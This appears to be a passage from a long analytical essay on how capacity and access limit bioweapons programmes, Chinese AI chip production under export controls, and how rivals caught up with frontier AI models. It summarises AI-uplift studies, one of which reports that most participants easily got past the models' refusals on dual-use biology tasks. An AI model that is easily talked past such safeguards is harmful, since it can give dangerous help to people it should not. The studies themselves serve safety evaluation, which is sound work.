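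Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit and held by particular people and teams. One controversial influenza study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and its eight-page article could not convey everything the team had learned. When the American and Soviet programmes moved work between sites or teams, they suffered long delays and repeated failures. Secrecy makes the loss of this knowledge more likely, because people in separate compartments cannot freely compare notes, and when someone leaves, colleagues may not know what that person knew.

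In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, but it secretly continued its programme for about two more decades. It recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk for Vector, an institute it founded in the 1970s. Even with training from experienced colleagues at another institute, they needed about five years to learn weapons work. American weapons scientists, who had started from scratch, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades. The difference suggests that experienced teachers save a lot of time, although Vector's staff also had thirty more years of published biology to draw on.

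*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews a book that describes the Soviet programme. According to the book, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff to concentrate on following correct procedures, and sometimes to fake results. The programme fell short of its military goals, but it was still dangerous. According to a newspaper report on a defector's warnings, it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria.

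Iraq's programme was also secret, but smaller. It began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but lost some of that capacity when the regime soon replaced professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks Iraq and Aum chose organisational models similar to the Soviet one without the Soviet Union's long history of biological research to compensate.

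Hymans, whose theory of nuclear programmes also emphasises management, agrees with much of this but finds it unclear how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly run. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may have helped, because its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference, while those in Iraq's smaller programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. This would fit the Soviet nuclear project, where Beria usually let scientists make the technical decisions. It would also mean that fragmentation, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats as a weakness, protected capacity in some cases.

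### How much do a few failures prove?

Hymans also complains that the book never defines success. Armed forces want a weapon with predictable effects that won't harm their own troops, so a programme can fall short of this and still endanger many people. He notes that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He also questions the book's claim that South Africa's programme failed, since it supplied the assassination weapons it was mainly meant to produce.

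Bleek counts Aum as one of only two known non-state efforts of its kind. The other was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI blamed them on a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, the two cases fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory, because an experienced specialist succeeded where well-funded outsiders failed. But two cases are too few to estimate how often a group like Aum would fail.

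Low numbers may also reflect a lack of interest. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that terrorist groups weigh a long and uncertain project against simpler attacks that they can carry out when they choose. Most would probably choose the simpler attack even if biological weapons were moderately easy to make. Some programmes may also have stayed hidden. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty for years on an enormous scale, and a smaller programme would be easier to conceal.

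Another objection is that the past may be a poor guide because biology now requires less skill. Kits, commercial services and automated equipment can take over tasks that researchers once learned by hand, as Matsushita's bread machine took over kneading. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new equipment still needs skilled users and that success still depends on teams that have worked together for a long time. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asks whether this will remain true of gene editing, which advanced rapidly as the book was nearing completion.

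Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological threats. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues conclude that governments should not count on inexperience to keep people safe.

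This is a fair criticism of loose talk about tacit knowledge, but most of those graduates had teachers and well-equipped laboratories. Experts may also forget how much they know. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he first said it would be easy. She asked him to go through the stages one at a time, and he kept thinking of more knowledge they would need until he changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Their revised views are still only opinions, and an experiment with real novices is better evidence.

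### Experiments on AI help for novices

Two experiments published in February 2026 tested whether AI could make up for a novice's lack of capacity. Both compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled parts of virus research. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

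In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either only with AI or only without it.

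| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Written and computer tasks |
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core sequence (4 of 77) | Accuracy of about 17% |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed it (5 of 76) | Accuracy of about 5% |
| Ratio, with 95% interval | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

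The laboratory result is much less certain. If 6.6 per cent of people finish without AI, the interval in the table is consistent with about 2 to 17 per cent finishing with it. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

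Other measures in the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

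One finding supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected novices to struggle to keep human cells alive and growing, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the group without AI managed it, compared with 69 per cent of the group with AI. Some tacit skills are evidently easier to learn alone than experts think.

### Why good answers may not help at the bench

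Both experiments used mostly the same generation of AI models, so better models cannot explain why AI helped so much more with written questions. Part of the explanation is that an expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice with a failed experiment may not know what went wrong or which details to mention, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Such a novice lacks what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

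Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

A laboratory project also needs several steps to go right in succession. If a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three steps, the chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 12.5 per cent. About seven novices in eight would still fail, and a trial of this size could easily miss the improvement.

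On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, novices with AI had no clear advantage over those without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so on the other tasks the AI may mostly have helped people find codified knowledge rather than use it. But the researchers also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help with it. Refusals were generally a weak barrier, since about 90 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

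### What newer models may change

The AI models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, which began with planning on a computer, 60 of the 77 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as making the right choice, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a final plan that could have worked.

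Twelve people finished the task, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. If the 31 people with faulty plans had been given good ones and succeeded at the same rate, the total would have roughly doubled, to about 25. This estimate probably overstates the effect of better advice, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

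Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit. But the researchers tested only the models' advice and did not give the new models to novices in a laboratory.

Newer models still have trouble deciding which experiment to run next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI systems the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and scored their proposals against what the laboratory had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The systems interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The scores may understate their judgement, since a good scientist could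 have chosen differently from the laboratory.

Real laboratory data are also messier than the data in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw results, because charts chosen for publication can leave out the ambiguity that scientists face every day. Professional researchers' experience seems similar to that of the novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

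Better AI models could have given Aum's virologist sound advice about bacteria, but they would not have stopped its leaders from exaggerating their progress or its members from panicking about the police. AI could still weaken the organisational barrier by letting one person do work that used to require several specialists. Fewer people would then have to share know-how in secret, and the history of large state programmes would become a less reliable guide.

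## Advanced chipmaking in China

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than the equipment for biological weapons, because only a few companies can supply some of the machines and parts needed to make them. China is the main current example of a country that has considerable capacity but has lost access. It has experienced engineers, rich customers and a government willing to spend heavily, but foreign suppliers are not allowed to sell it their best equipment.

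### From design to finished chip

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Making one takes five main steps, and factories repeat the second and third for each layer of the chip.

| Step | What happens | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the circuits | Nvidia (United States), with Huawei the leader in China |
| Lithography | A machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon disc called a wafer | ASML (Netherlands) |
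| Etching and deposition | Machines cut away material along the pattern and add new layers | American and Japanese companies |
| Memory | Factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory with thousands of tiny wires | TSMC (Taiwan) |

TSMC also makes most of the world's advanced processors from other companies' designs. Its main Chinese rival is SMIC.

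The most important chipmaking step here is lithography, which uses light to print a chip's circuits. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, so a factory can fit more transistors (tiny switches) on a chip. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Only ASML sells the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength about a fourteenth as long.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is by adding up the squares of every company's percentage market share. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000, the maximum, because one company has the whole market. Packaging scores 8,100, because one company does close to 90 per cent of it, and HBM scores 4,174. Cloud computing, where politicians worry more about monopoly, scores 1,410.

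### Controls and relaxations since 2018

The United States began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China. ASML says it has never sold one there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). In 2019 the American government also barred companies from supplying Huawei without a licence.

In October 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls, covering advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips calculated about as fast as the banned ones but exchanged data with each other more slowly. The United States banned them too in October 2023, and Nvidia switched to the H20, which calculated far more slowly but had very good memory. Japan had begun requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands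 did the same for ASML's better DUV machines in September. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. By May 2026 officials had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but they were listed in the records as "Approved, not shipped".

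In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' indirect access to American chips. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exporters would need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to prevent Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November. That same month, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. The department was therefore restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad while trying to speed up some chip sales to China.

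### Smuggled and rented chips

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak calculating speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest alleged case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China, and state in the indictment that servers worth $510 million arrived. In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved where the rest went.

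Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first estimate, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, started from known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains. The second, about 700,000, started from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden. For example, 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 125,000 if investigators catch 80 per cent of smuggled chips, but a million if they catch 10 per cent. Epoch considered both rates plausible.

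Trade records offer some evidence of smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is what one would expect if smugglers hid the destination from Malaysian officials but had no reason to hide the goods on arrival in China, where selling the banned chips is legal.

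Renting chips was also usually legal, since a Chinese company could pay for time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates this rented computing power at about a million H100-equivalents, more than its estimate for any other source, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That range may be too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, which is wide because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are.

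ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would be a problem if the chips were scattered across many countries, but a large cluster in one place should work, because the chips in a training run need fast connections to each other, not to the engineers. The greater weakness of renting is that a supplier or a government can end it at short notice, as may happen under the November rule.

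### Making chips with older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with DUV light in several passes. Each additional pass prints lines between the existing ones, which takes more machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

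Defects matter more when the pieces of silicon, called dies, are large. If defects fall randomly on a wafer at a rate of $D$ per square centimetre, the share of dies of area $A$ that have none is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

The yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, probably because it expected to rely much more on SMIC. If there were one defect for every five square centimetres, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 26 to 45 per cent and the number of good dies per wafer from about 28 to 79.

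The real yields are uncertain. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, modelled SMIC's yield and capacity because neither was observable. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that a few per cent of this would be enough for more than a million dies. The example's yield of 79 good dies per wafer supports this. Five per cent of 45,000 wafers a month is 27,000 wafers a year, which would produce 2.1 million dies, or about a million chips. If the yield were much lower, SMIC could compensate by giving Huawei more wafers.

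China's AI chip output in 2025 is a poor guide to what its factories could make, because many of the dies were foreign. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that Huawei used shell companies to order processors from TSMC. When investigators took apart a Huawei 910C, they found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

### Why memory became the bottleneck

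Chinese companies bought as much HBM as they could before the American controls began. Samsung alone delivered about 7 million stacks in the month before the controls took effect, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

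Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 shows how the company has stretched its supply:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use no HBM. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. Huawei therefore aims the 950PR at processing a user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but less data transfer to and from memory. The 950DT is better suited to generating the answer.

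Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker. Huawei's 950DT calculates about half as fast as an H100.

Huawei would be much further behind Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM. Epoch divides that larger gap into two factors: how many times more usable HBM Nvidia has, and how many times more computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte.

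$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

In 2026, having as much HBM as Nvidia would cut Huawei's disadvantage from 200 times to 2.7 times, while having chips as good as Nvidia's would cut it only to 73 times, so memory is clearly the bottleneck. By 2028, the same two changes would leave gaps of 9 and 11 times respectively, so better chips would help almost as much as more memory. This comparison assumes that SMIC could make enough processors to go with all the extra memory, which is doubtful for a 73-fold increase.

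Huawei is trying to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Huawei's software is also a problem. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had access to the chips, so the bottleneck was capacity.

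### The attempt to build lithography machines

Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes them as strong in etching and deposition but producing only five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Those five are still an advance, since before 2026 China had only prototypes of the more advanced type of DUV machine.

*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huawei pays for much of this work and persuades factories to try the results. SMIC is testing the leading machine. China already had scattered suppliers but lacked a company with enough money and influence to make a factory rely on an unproven tool, so part of the missing capacity was organisational. Access is also still a problem, because the machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which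 says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

An EUV machine is much harder to build. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce light, then focuses the light with mirrors that take months to make. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. In August 2026, James still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips.

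Former ASML engineers built the machine. China had been recruiting chip specialists from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. When he joined the project, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. People familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. As Gilli and Gilli point out, one engineer carries only a small part of a team's knowledge, but China hired a group, including a former head of light-source technology at ASML.

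The project is also training people who have never worked at ASML. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from foreign lithography machines while a camera over each desk records what they do. The recordings capture some tacit knowledge so that others can study it. The laboratory also buys parts from old ASML machines through second-hand markets and intermediaries, so it still depends on access to the foreign technology it is trying to replace.

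The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China should be faster because it is copying a machine that works. But making one working chip is far from volume production, which needs many machines running day and night and factory staff who have learned to use them.

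In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, demonstrated a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. Other things being equal, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer as a 250-watt one. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to bring its source to market, and the source is only one part of an EUV machine.

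### Do controls preserve the lead or hasten self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in output. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch's forecast that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. The article also says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. The claim is roughly right only for chips with Chinese HBM.

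Reuters' sources inside the Chinese effort said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Their account is better evidence that the controls work, because people trying to defeat the controls have little obvious reason to exaggerate their effect.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Having more customers also helps Huawei find faults in its software, so its capacity grows with use. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. A Huawei executive, who is not a neutral source,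 has said that domestic companies have largely overcome the restrictions.

These facts show that the Chinese industry is growing, but not that it would have grown more slowly without controls. China began its drive for self-sufficiency in about 2019, three years before the main American controls. It also restricted purchases of the H20 just after the United States had allowed sales again, which suggests that the government would have protected Huawei even without the controls. But the timing also fits the explanation that China was reacting to the earlier measures against Huawei and EUV sales, and that it refused the H20 because it had learned not to depend on American permission.

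The controls have also had too many gaps to show what strict ones would do. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* criticized them in 2023 because China was still importing billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools and had bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s. Like Britain's old bans on exporting machinery, the controls have made the technology slower and more expensive to get.

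The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Until about 2028, the evidence strongly favours the view that controls preserve the American lead in computing power, since Chinese factories cannot replace what the controls keep out. After 2030, the outcome depends largely on whether China can produce EUV machines in quantity. If it can, the controls will have delayed China by perhaps a decade and lost American companies a very large market.

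### Comparing Chinese and American computing power

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch's October 2026 analysis of customs and production records. Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

ChinaTalk's estimate is useful here because it lists each source separately. It gives China 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, reached almost the same total. Removing one source at a time gives these results:

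| What the total includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| All chips in China, plus those rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |
| The same, without rented chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Also without smuggled chips | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Only Huawei chips and legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 1.2 million | 6% |

The second row is close to the estimate from customs records. The last row is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That estimate counts only those three suppliers and leaves out smuggled chips.

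Older figures, based on lists of large computing clusters known in 2025, put China at about 15 per cent and the United States at about three quarters. The lists cover only part of either country's chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese entries in such data include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds.

China's total also depends on the unit used. H100-equivalents measure calculating speed but not memory, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as 224,000. According to ChinaTalk, though, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model for users. Counting the two as equal would add almost 1.3 million to China's total. But estimates based on peak speed don't account for Huawei's weaker software or for broken smuggled chips that Nvidia will not repair.

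Any total also goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 exceeds ChinaTalk's worldwide total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Unless smuggling and renting grew about as fast, China's share probably fell during the year. The American licences could change this. If the 879,000 approved chips are each about as fast as an H100, delivering them would double what China gets from Huawei in 2026.

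For training a single large model, the number of chips in one place matters more than the national total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. On these figures, Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 combined.

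## Catching up with leading AI models, 2020–2026

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet its best models have usually trailed the leading American ones by months rather than years. It is easiest to see how later developers catch up in the history of GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, because one researcher traced who matched it and what held everyone else back.

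### Who matched GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and the model could then translate, answer questions and write essays. The company sold access to it over the internet but kept its 175 billion weights private. Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study from late 2022.

DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of OpenAI's announcement. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the announcement. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried, but its best model was much smaller. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had developed a comparable model on its own in those two years.

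Meta's copy scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Cottier added a note in January 2023 that it was probably much less capable overall. The first downloadable model that he thought was probably better than GPT-3 came from China. Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu announced it in August 2022, and researchers had to apply for the weights.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
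|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates, and some are rough. GPT-3's final training run could have cost between $5 million and $33 million. Much of the fall in cost came from newer Nvidia chips, which could do this work up to six times as efficiently.

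Cottier concluded that getting compute was the main obstacle, followed by hiring experienced engineers. A typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Data cost far less, and most of the methods were public. Spending is an imperfect measure of scarcity, though, because a company with money may still fail to find people who know how to train a model of this size.

The history of BLOOM, a 2022 model, is better evidence that compute was the bottleneck. More than a thousand researchers joined the project, and French public agencies paid more than $3 million for its compute. The researchers already had much of the skill they needed, so the grant increased their access but left their capacity much the same. Cottier ranks such sponsorship second among the factors that sped up development, after publicity about GPT-3 and ahead of free software tools.

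Skill and compute could also substitute for each other. In Cottier's model, the compute budget needed to copy GPT-3 is

$$B = \frac{K \, D \, P}{U}$$

where $P$ is the list price of renting chips for the final run if they worked at full speed, about $0.8 million in 2022. $K$ is total compute as a multiple of the final run, $D$ the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and $U$ the fraction of the chips' full speed that it achieves. A leading laboratory with its own chips might manage $K = 2$, $D = 0.3$ and $U = 0.5$, and spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have $K = 5$, $D = 0.63$ and $U = 0.3$, and spend $8.6 million. Fewer mistakes and faster code account for a factor of about four in that difference, and cheaper chips for a factor of about two.

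DeepMind and Google had enough chips and skill from the start. Cottier thinks they were slower than OpenAI because they had not realised how useful a very large language model would be. They lacked the willingness to build one until OpenAI showed what GPT-3 could do.

### Running a model and developing one

Once BLOOM's weights were public, anyone could run it on rented chips for about $240 a day. In a day it could generate 150 million words, for which OpenAI would have charged about $4,000. Cottier estimated that a very good computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could get it working within three months. The $6 million Meta spent on compute to develop OPT-175B would have paid for running BLOOM for 68 years.

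Cottier's estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model themselves was probably too low. One reader replied that a similar model had taken about five hours and $10 to get working. Access had therefore been the bottleneck for small-scale use, and releasing the weights removed it.

Cottier first estimated that compute for the largest worthwhile deployment of a model would cost about a fifth as much as compute for its development. In February 2023 he revised this, saying that the most successful models use far more compute serving customers than in development. Development still remained the harder barrier for newcomers, because a company can add chips as its customers arrive but has to pay for training before it has a model to sell.

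### DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals

DeepSeek, which grew out of an investment fund, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had shown the first models of this type in September 2024 without explaining how it trained them. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

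Investors were alarmed partly because DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) treats this as proof that expensive training never gave the leading companies a lasting advantage. The figure doesn't prove this, because it covers the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, but not earlier experiments. Cottier estimates that such experiments brought the total cost of GPT-3 to four times that of its final run. DeepSeek also benefited from starting after others had shown what worked.

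The lead within China has since changed hands several times. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek retook the lead in April 2026 with V4. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 then topped a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself, and Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3. By December a fourth company, MiniMax, had the highest-ranked Chinese model on one leading index. The skills needed to build a strong model had evidently spread well beyond one exceptional team.

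### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14). CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier.

CAISI used a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as a question of unknown difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task, so a model with rating $R$ solves a task of difficulty $D$ with probability

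$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{-(R-D)/200}}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve 90 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 42 per cent of the time, and on one that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed 7 per cent of the time.

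Converting a gap in scores into months requires another choice, because the top score jumps when a company releases a better model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three options, which give different lags for DeepSeek-R1. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (137) and its o1 from December (143). The lag is four months if measured from o1-mini, which R1 had beaten, and one month if measured from o1, which it had not. Drawing a straight line between the two American models gives a lag of about three months.

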